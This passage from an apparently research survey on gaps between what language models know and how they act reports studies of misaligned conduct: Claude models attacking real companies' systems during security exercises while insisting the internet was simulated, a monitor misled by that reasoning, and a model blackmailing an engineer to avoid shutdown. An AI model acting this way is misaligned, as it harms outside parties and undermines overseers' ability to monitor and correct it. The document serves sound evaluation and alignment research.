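For the rating +1, the precision $P$ is the share of values encouraged in the replies that the model had also said to encourage. The recall $R$ is the share of values it had said to encourage that the replies did encourage. Rakshit and colleagues compared four models on 500 of the requests:

| Alignment rate | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
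|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reply | 0.453 | 0.477 | 0.477 | 0.442 |
| Reply after reasoning | 0.415 | 0.498 | 0.432 | 0.399 |
| Random labels | 0.303 | 0.307 | 0.284 | 0.302 |

Reasoning lowered the rate by about four points in three models and raised it by two in Gemini 3 Flash, so it did not close the gap. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, meaning that the model appears to reason from principles but gives advice that does not follow them.

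The gap between stated and expressed values looks smaller on a second measure than a rate of 0.45 might suggest if read as models ignoring their values more than half the time. This measure, the alignment distance, adds up the differences between the stated and expressed ratings and divides by 20, the largest possible total. Over all the requests, GPT-4o's distance was 0.169 for direct replies and 0.179 after reasoning. Reasoning therefore raised the total difference across ten values only slightly, from about 3.4 points to 3.6, and at least 64% of the ratings matched exactly in each condition.

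Much of the remaining difference may come from values that a reply does not mention, which the scoring treats as neutral. Suppose a model states that advice about a sick parent should encourage benevolence, security and independence, and then writes, "Go home, your mother needs you." The reply encourages benevolence and does not oppose the other two, but it counts as two mismatches. GPT-4o took a position on almost five values per request, more than a short reply can easily express. Under the scoring prompts, the judges also had to leave out any value that did not change the recommendation, or that they were unsure about. Counting only the replies that went against a stated value would give a better measure of conflict.

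Rakshit and colleagues' explanation has the same problem. They found that GPT-4o's reasoning often mentioned a value that its reply then left out. This happened to 83% of the mentions of power but only 32% of the mentions of security. They suggest that later training taught the model to give socially acceptable answers. However, GPT-4o had stated in fewer than 1% of cases that advice should encourage power. Its reasoning may have mentioned power only to reject it, in which case leaving power out of the advice was consistent with its stated values.

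Rakshit and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite its direct replies, following notes on which values were missing or overemphasized. The alignment rate rose from 0.451 to 0.577 after two rounds. Revising the reasoning instead had almost no effect. The model could therefore express the values it had endorsed, which meets the first half of the criterion. The second half is doubtful, since users had asked for advice, not a reply reflecting ten ratings they had never seen. Human judges preferred the rewritten replies about two thirds of the time, but they were judging which reply better showed the stated values, not which gave better advice. A fairer test of a production deficiency would show the model its own ratings and ask it to follow them.

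In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) looked for plainer contradictions by asking 30 models to do clearly unethical office tasks with ordinary workplace tools. Models made a substantive tool call in 16,822 cases, and in 8.57% of these an AI judge found a harmful call together with a refusal or an objection. The share was 50% for Llama 4 Scout, while three models made no such calls.

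### Models that acted on real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines whether four Claude models knew what they were doing when they broke into other organizations' systems during security exercises built by an outside company. In each exercise, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's first report, in July, described the task as open-ended, with no prescribed method. The prompts said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. No prompt listed the systems the model was allowed to target.

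In July, Anthropic judged that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It based this on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet simulated. In September it withdrew that judgment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's statements. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models discounted signs that the targets were real, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

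The three models that Anthropic studied closely differed in what they said and in what stopped them.

| | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated view during the run | The internet is simulated | The internet is a replica, until it recognized a real company | The company is real but part of the exercise |
| Evidence it called real during the run | 1% | 31% | not tested |
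| Same evidence called real by a separate copy | 79% | 66% | not tested |
| Change that stopped the original attack in every replay | A message that the target was on the public internet | A sentence in its own reasoning that the target was real | A note from the operator that access was forbidden |

### Why Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 discounted the evidence

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident without the rest of the run. The copies classified 79% of the results as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real only three times. It had described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

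Anthropic also paused replays of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% some 180 actions later, and then to almost zero. It rose again to between 30% and 40% after the system condensed the run's history for the second time. The accumulated text may therefore have made the model less likely to admit possible effects. The model also admitted possible harm more often when the question included a promise that its operators would not read the answer (27%, compared with 13%).

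The strongest evidence comes from replays in which Anthropic changed what the model saw just before it committed to its plan. When the signs of a real system were stronger, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays either way. If a mistaken belief had been the only cause, weakening that belief should have reduced the actions too.

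This changed only when one added line unmistakably identified the target as a live machine on the public internet. The model then never continued by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 seems to have stopped only when it was certain, and a good chance of harming outsiders was not enough.

The model's replies to follow-up questions fit this reading. When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked it why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

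Anthropic also used experimental tools that turn a model's activations into written descriptions. In 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tools described that environment as real. The tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

### The case for plain ignorance

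Much of Mythos 5's error may still have been an honest mistake. The prompt was false, but the model had good reason to trust it, because security exercises normally run in isolation and many of its training tasks took place in simulations. The fresh copies that recognized 79% of the evidence never saw that prompt. They also had to say whether each result was real, a question the model in the incident could ignore. A fairer comparison would give the copies the original instructions along with each result.

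Even a strong initial belief should give way to enough evidence, though. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each new result is four times as likely on the real internet. After four independent results, the odds of reality are

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 4^4 \approx 2.6$$

or about 72%. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. The best defence is that the results were not independent, because one elaborate replica of the internet would explain them all. Both Mythos 5 and the internal research model adopted this explanation.

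The defence is stronger for the internal research model. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing and debating whether the internet was real, and some results did point to a simulation. For example, a well-known public file store was missing. When this stage was replayed, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Mythos 5 ran no systematic test, even though its plan involved steps that would make little sense in an exercise.

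A separate incident may help determine how much the false prompt mattered. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access. The September assessment did not examine what the model believed in that case.

### Applying the criterion to the incidents

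Mythos 5 meets both halves of the criterion. It could have stopped, because in 90% of replays it stopped at once when a user message had just told it to stay within the systems named in its task. It could also recognize evidence of real systems, at least out of context. But the criterion depends only on what a model could distinguish, so an honest mistake would also meet it if the model would have avoided that mistake in other circumstances. Doubts about the simulation changed what the model said but not what it did, which is better evidence of another aim.

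When the model took three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40% of replays, so having another aim does not fully explain its behavior either. The rule was still in the model's context, but its recent activity apparently had more influence on it than the rule did. This is a failure of strategy use, and repeating the reminder at every step might prevent it.

Claude Opus 4.7 looks closer to a production deficiency. It knew that the company was real, so adding proof of this made no difference. In 75% of answers, it said that it had permission. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not. It evidently had the rule about permission available but almost never applied it unprompted. When a notice on the company's system forbade access, the model engaged with the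 system in 23% of replays, down from 69%, and almost all of the remaining engagement was reading. It evidently set aside its aim of finishing the exercise once it considered permission.

The internal research model stopped during the incident after recognizing a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from the same point, so that one stop is weak evidence of good judgment. The model may have lacked an acceptable way to give up. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end an impossible task without penalty, it quit in every replay within four turns of losing its original target. The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command did not work. Neither result fits a fixed aim of completing the task whatever the consequences.

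An evaluator who relies on stated beliefs can repeat the mistake Anthropic made in July. One of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reviews records of other models' work, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the written reasoning was included and about 50% when it was removed. The repeated claims that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too.

### Training on advice and reasons

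Anthropic had already tried to correct a similar failure in older models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can protect itself or its assigned goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted wrongly in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests.

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training the model on similar cases. They generated thousands of dilemmas like those in the tests and kept only the answers in which the AI resisted the temptation. To get better answers, they then added instructions about honesty, rules and human oversight to the prompt, and removed them before training. The new answers showed the same good conduct but explained more of the ethical reasons for it.

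A very different set of examples contained only conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. The model had nothing to gain and no action to take.

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Wrongdoing in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with fuller ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
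| The same, with reasons and more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the test. It also carried over better to a separate automated audit for a wider range of misbehaviour, where the model trained on advice did best overall and training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training had included such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

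Training a model on cases like those in the test lowers the score that would have shown evaluators the problem, but the problem may persist in other kinds of cases.

The quality of the advice in the training conversations, and of the reasons given for it, mattered far more than practice at discussing dilemmas. In the last step of preparing the advice, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate of wrongdoing in the tests was 19%, hardly lower than with no training.

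Other training material that contained no cases resembling the test also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

### Missing knowledge, missing use or a changed aim

Missing knowledge is the least likely explanation for the original failures. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the first drafts of the advice that Kutasov and colleagues later used to train it, so it could already produce much of what it learned from. However, it was given parts of the constitution when it rewrote the drafts, and these may have supplied some principles. The model also behaved better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. Changing the name adds no information about whether sabotage is wrong, but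 it can affect which conduct the model treats as fitting.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the failures to a gap in training. Most of Claude's safety training was ordinary conversation without tools. When faced with a dramatic scenario and the power to act, the model fell back on what it had learned about AI behavior from its original training text, including science fiction. By this account, the model failed to use as an agent the good values it had available as an adviser, and training on advice would have made those values easier to apply.

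However, the model's explanations suggest that the training changed its aim rather than its recall of its values. In a printed example from before the training, the model writes that its plan could count as blackmail, then puts its assigned goal first. In an example from after the training, it considers the same option and writes that the goal doesn't justify it. The ethical concern appears in both examples but outweighs the goal only in the second. These are only two examples, though, and a written explanation may not reveal what caused the choice.

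A supplied-strategy test could help show whether a model is failing to use values it already has or acting on another aim. Before any training, an evaluator could ask the model to consider what it would advise a person in its position to do, and then let it act. If wrongdoing fell to about 1%, the model had mainly failed to use its values. If it gave good advice and then resorted to blackmail anyway, another aim would be the better explanation. The evaluator could also vary how strongly the prompt stresses the assigned goal. A model acting on that goal should do more wrong as the emphasis grows, even when it is first asked to consider what it would advise.

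Training on advice did not prevent the 2026 incidents. Anthropic has applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every model released since Opus 4.5, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. But it left some other tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, ones that are impossible to complete legitimately and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left them out partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version trained on a broader set of alignment tasks averaged about 2.8.

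## How the experiments compare and how to choose between them

Anthropic first judged what its models believed from what they wrote, then withdrew that judgment after varying the evidence the models were shown. The conclusions of the other experiments also depend on what the researchers counted as knowledge and what they changed. The last column gives the rival explanation that is hardest to rule out.

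| Experiment | What counted as knowing | What counted as doing | Supplied or removed | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines (Schmied and colleagues) | Giving the right button the highest value | Pressing that button | The instruction to follow the rule; later, forced first presses and sample games | The model was trying to win a short game |
| Concepts (Mancoridis and colleagues) | A correct definition | Classifying, writing and editing examples | Nothing | Other demands of the tasks |
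| Missing words (Xia and colleagues) | Choosing the word from a list | Producing the word | Answer options; the first letter | Guessing from the options or the hint |
| Tower of Hanoi (Shojaee and colleagues) | Having the algorithm in the prompt | A full list of legal moves that reaches the goal | The algorithm | Giving up on a long answer |
| Unfamiliar languages (Sharma and colleagues) | Having a stronger agent's advice | Programs that pass every hidden test | Advice, then working code | The code also supplied know-how |
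| Stockroom (Deb and Krishnan) | Naming a hidden problem in the rationale | Low total cost and no empty shelves | Nothing | The model had no rule for turning a diagnosis into an order |
| Paired questions (Li and colleagues) | Right answers to every factual probe | Choosing a right next action | Facts, the model's own answers, the next sub-goal | The probes missed something the choice depended on |
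| Grid world (*The belief-action gap in language model agents*) | Position, key and door, read from activations | A move that fits the decoded belief and the inferred values | Different reasoning text; edited activations | The inferred values were wrong |
| Saved notes (Singh and colleagues) | Having a saved item that covers the mistake | Using the item and avoiding the mistake | Nothing | The item was poor |
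| Forgetting (Zheng and colleagues) | Answering after retraining on other people's facts | Answering without the retraining | The retraining | The retraining leaked answers |
| Stated values (Rakshit and colleagues) | Ratings of ten values | The values that the advice encouraged | Written reasoning; notes for revision | The scoring treated silence as a mismatch |
| Security exercises (Anthropic) | Fresh copies of the model recognizing real systems | Staying within the exercise | Stronger evidence; reminders | Reasonable trust in a false prompt |

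### Which kinds of knowledge amount to a policy

In several of these experiments, models had correct knowledge but then acted wrongly, though the kind of knowledge differed. It was a calculation in the slot-machine game, a diagnosis in the stockroom, a set of facts in the household tasks and a decoded belief in the grid world.

A diagnosis such as "the port is congested" does not specify the right order. An agent's position and the map in its prompt determine the best move, but the agent still has to find the route. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm gives every move, and so does a finished list of values for the slot machines if the player also knows to press the button with the highest value. Only the algorithm and the list with its rule amount to knowing a policy. A model that has only the diagnosis, or only the position and map, may act wrongly because it lacks a policy.

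*The belief-action gap in language model agents* describes three moves in which the agent walked into a wall, even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. That fact alone would rule out the move under any sensible policy, so these are better examples of failed execution than most of the agent's other mistakes. But they are three selected cases, and the agent may not have considered the wall when it moved.

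Models with the same knowledge can also perform very differently. In one set of cooking-game situations, Li and colleagues found that Jev and Gemma-4-31B both answered every factual probe correctly, yet Jev chose a right action in 95% of cases and Gemma in 73%. A right action is also weak evidence that the model knew the facts. In a set of software histories, both models chose the right action all 300 times, but Jev answered only 85% of the factual probes correctly and Gemma 97%.

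It also matters whether an experiment measures action by a single choice or by the result of a long run. Single choices are better for finding the cause of a failure because they show more clearly where it occurred. Deb and Krishnan point out that an empty shelf can result from an order placed weeks earlier, so a correct diagnosis in the week the shelf is empty may come too late to help. Full runs are better for checking that a remedy works.

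### Choosing a design

The choice of design depends partly on what the evaluator can access. Separate questions, supplied strategies and repeated runs need only the model's answers. Activation probes need its internal activity, and the recovery test for forgotten facts needs permission to retrain the model. A reference policy given only the information the model has usually needs a simulated world with known probabilities, but it can show how much bad decisions reduce performance when the model has to guess at hidden conditions.

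Reading the model's rationale takes little effort, but a rationale can leave out or misstate what the model knows. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, describes how AI systems may become harder to monitor.

Rationales also need a reliable grader. Deb and Krishnan had a second language model grade 100 of the stockroom rationales, and it listed exactly the same problems as the first grader in only 43% of them. The main results depend on which of the real problems each rationale named, and the two graders agreed on that in 89% of the rationales. An evaluator who wanted to count false alarms would need better labels.

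### An order of tests

The tests work best in an order that removes simple explanations first.

The answer key is the first thing to check. In the three simulators that Li and colleagues used, between 5% and 42% of the choices marked wrong were optimal, depending on the system and the simulator. The rest of the test needs checking too. Singh and colleagues counted a chess game as lost if a tool call timed out, and such a loss is weak evidence of how well the agent plays.

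It also helps to measure how much each mistake affects the task. Across the fourteen better fast systems that Li and colleagues tested, 86–90% of the wrong choices in household tasks added at most one step. In the cooking game, 20% of the errors made after misreading a fact ruined the task, compared with 6% of those made after reading everything correctly. Misreadings may therefore deserve attention first even where they are less common.

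Next, the evaluator should ask the model for the facts, in queries separate from the one that asks for the action. If the answers are wrong, the evaluator should correct the facts before testing anything else. If the answers are right, the evaluator should check that the facts are enough to determine a right action.

When the facts do suffice, changing one of them shows whether the model uses it. Li and colleagues edited single fields in customer-service records so that the company's policy required a different action. Four models, including Jev and Gemma, answered every factual question about the edited records correctly. But in 83 matched comparisons, they changed their action only 22–57% of the time. In the other cases, the new fact did not guide their choice, even though they could report it.

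The next step is to supply the strategy, both with and without the facts, and check whether the model follows it. The prompt needs a control, because drawing attention to a question can help even without an answer. Li and colleagues put the factual questions into the prompt, either alone or with the model's own answers, for a sample of 2,783 situations from all their domains. For most fast systems, the questions alone raised accuracy by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points, and adding the answers raised the gain to between 2.1 and 4.7 points. An evaluator who tested only the version with answers would have credited the facts with an improvement that came largely from the questions.

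If giving the model the strategy does not help, the experimenter can supply the next step or working code. Success with the next step suggests that the model could not plan it, and success with code suggests that it could not build or run the procedure. Both kinds of help can give away part of the answer, so they belong late in the sequence. Finally, repeating the runs that still fail shows whether the model makes the same mistake each time.

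### Two changes that work only together

Suppose a support agent has failed 100 refund tasks, each several times. To decide correctly, it needs the facts of the case, such as whether the parcel arrived damaged, and a strategy for applying the refund rules in order. The evaluator runs all 100 tasks again under four conditions:

| Tasks rescued | No strategy supplied | Strategy supplied |
|---|---|---|
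| No facts supplied | 0 | 3 |
| Facts supplied | 2 | 30 |

An evaluator who tested one change at a time would see only the 2 and the 3, and would conclude that missing facts and a missing strategy explain at most 5 of the failures. The other 95 would look like tasks beyond the model's ability, or perhaps like evidence of another aim. But the two changes together rescue 30 tasks, so at least 25 tasks needed both. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the separate effects:

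$$30 - 2 - 3 + 0 = 25$$

Starting with both the facts and the strategy and removing one at a time misleads in the opposite direction, by overstating what each contributes. Removing the facts loses 27 of the 30 rescues and removing the strategy loses 28, which add up to 55 if treated as separate contributions. There is no single correct way to divide the 30 rescues between facts and strategy, because each is nearly useless without the other.

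Real interactions vary a good deal, so an evaluator cannot know in advance whether the joint gain from two kinds of help will be much larger than the sum of their separate gains. When Li and colleagues supplied facts and the next sub-goal in household tasks, the joint gain was no more than the sum for nine of twelve systems and exceeded it by at most 4 points for the other three. On the Korean law server, two weak prompts together raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by far more than the sum of their separate gains.

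Testing every combination of three changes takes eight conditions, and four changes take sixteen. An experimenter can start with fewer conditions by testing no change, each change alone, and all of them together, then test the remaining combinations if the gain from all the changes together is not close to the sum of the separate gains. This can still miss a change that does harm only in certain combinations.

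### What repeated runs add

A model that fails a task ten times may make the same mistake every time or a different one each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by splitting a model's error into a consistent part, the bias, and a varying part, the variance. Their main measure is the varying part's share of the total error over all questions $i$:

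$$\text{error}_i = \text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i, \qquad \text{varying share} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

The calculation is simplest for a test that a model either passes or fails. If it passes with probability $p$, the error is the failure rate:

$$1 - p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Suppose two models each pass half of their attempts at ten tests. One always passes the same five and fails the rest, so its varying share is 0. The other passes each test half of the time, so its varying share is 0.5. Trying again can help only the second model.

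Evaluators should also record which wrong answer the model chooses each time. If a model never answers a four-option question correctly, pass-or-fail scoring counts all of its error as consistent, even if its wrong answers vary. If the evaluator instead compares the chosen options using squared differences, the varying share of the error is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong option and one third for a model that picks the three wrong options equally often.

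Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. As models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variation between answers to the same question. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error from variation stayed level or rose with model size, although the trend was noisy.

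Harder questions also tend to make models reason for longer, so the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer answers still varied more, although accuracy was about the same. A post on LessWrong, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, objects that the extra variation may reflect the questions rather than the models, because a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one. The split does not rule this out. The objection matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know whether a particular failure is repeatable.

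The varying share can be large even when a model is almost always right. The discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is a thousand times smaller. The evaluator therefore needs the total error as well as the share. For the multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues also used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompts, so a model that responded consistently to each set but differently to different sets would count as varying.

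### Reading consistent and varying errors

Errors that vary between runs suggest unreliable execution, especially if the model gives the right facts and the right next step whenever it is asked. Without that check, the errors could also come from a model that does not know the answer and guesses differently each time. A model pursuing a different aim can also produce varying results, as when Claude Mythos 5 acted outside its exercise in some replays but not others.

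A model that keeps making the same error may lack knowledge, have a fixed bias or be pursuing another aim. Researchers can test for missing knowledge by supplying it. Reordering or renaming the options can reveal a bias such as Llama's preference for the letter A, and changing the rewards or the wording of the goal can reveal another aim.

Another LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that inconsistent errors have several causes: an agent may lose track of a much earlier instruction, fail to look for information it could have found, or weigh its values wrongly. The post proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision, then giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more information, and treating any remaining failures as problems with its values. The post predicts that lost instructions are the most common cause but presents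 no data. The proposed tests are useful, though failures that remain after both could equally come from poor planning or a missing strategy.

The number of runs matters when an evaluator wants to claim that a model cannot do something. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will fail five times in a row 59% of the time, but thirty times in a row only 4% of the time. When Xia and colleagues counted English words that models could not produce, the failure rate fell by more than a third, from 35.1% after two attempts to 22.3% after 21.

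### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

| Result of the tests | Likely diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The action was as good as the one in the key, or the test itself broke down | No failure by the model | Correct the key or the test |
| Wrong answers about the facts | Misreading, or information the agent never found | Present the information more clearly or improve the search |
| A reminder with no new content restores the right action | Production deficiency | Put the reminder next to the decision |
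| A reminder fails but a full explanation of the strategy works | Missing strategy | Teach it, in the prompt or by training |
| The model follows the strategy but gains little | Utilization deficiency | Add what the strategy lacks, or use another |
| The strategy fails but the next step works | Missing plan | Use a planner or a stronger model for that step |
| The strategy fails but working code succeeds | Missing know-how or poor execution | Let a program do that part |
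| Single steps are right but full runs fail in varying ways | Unreliable execution | Use shorter runs, checks or voting |
| The choice changes with the order or names of the options | Fixed bias | Use neutral names and average over several orders |
| The choice changes with the strength of a competing goal | Another aim | Change the training, and limit what the agent can do meanwhile |
| An old ability returns after retraining on other material | Lost access | Retrain briefly on a few old examples |

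Some remedies work only for certain tasks. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced the varying part of the error in proportion to the number of answers but left the consistent part unchanged. They add that averaging is impractical for many actions in the world, because an agent usually cannot undo an action and try again. The agent can still compare several proposed actions before carrying one out. Having a program apply the rules works only if someone can write the rules down.

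A remedy doesn't have to be applied to every decision. In the rule-following tasks, Li and colleagues gave Jev its own answers about the facts only when its confidence in its first choice was below 70%. This required a second request in 38% of situations but achieved about four fifths of the gain from doing it every time.

Any remedy also has to be tested on tasks that the model already gets right. In the broader sample of 2,783 situations, supplying the model's own answers corrected 25–34% of the cases where four of the fast systems had read the facts correctly but chosen wrongly. It also spoiled 2–4% of the choices that had been right, and there were about five times as many of those. At those rates, correcting 30 of 100 failures would mean spoiling 15 of 500 successes, so the net gain would be 15 rather than the 30 an evaluator would expect from rerunning only the failures.
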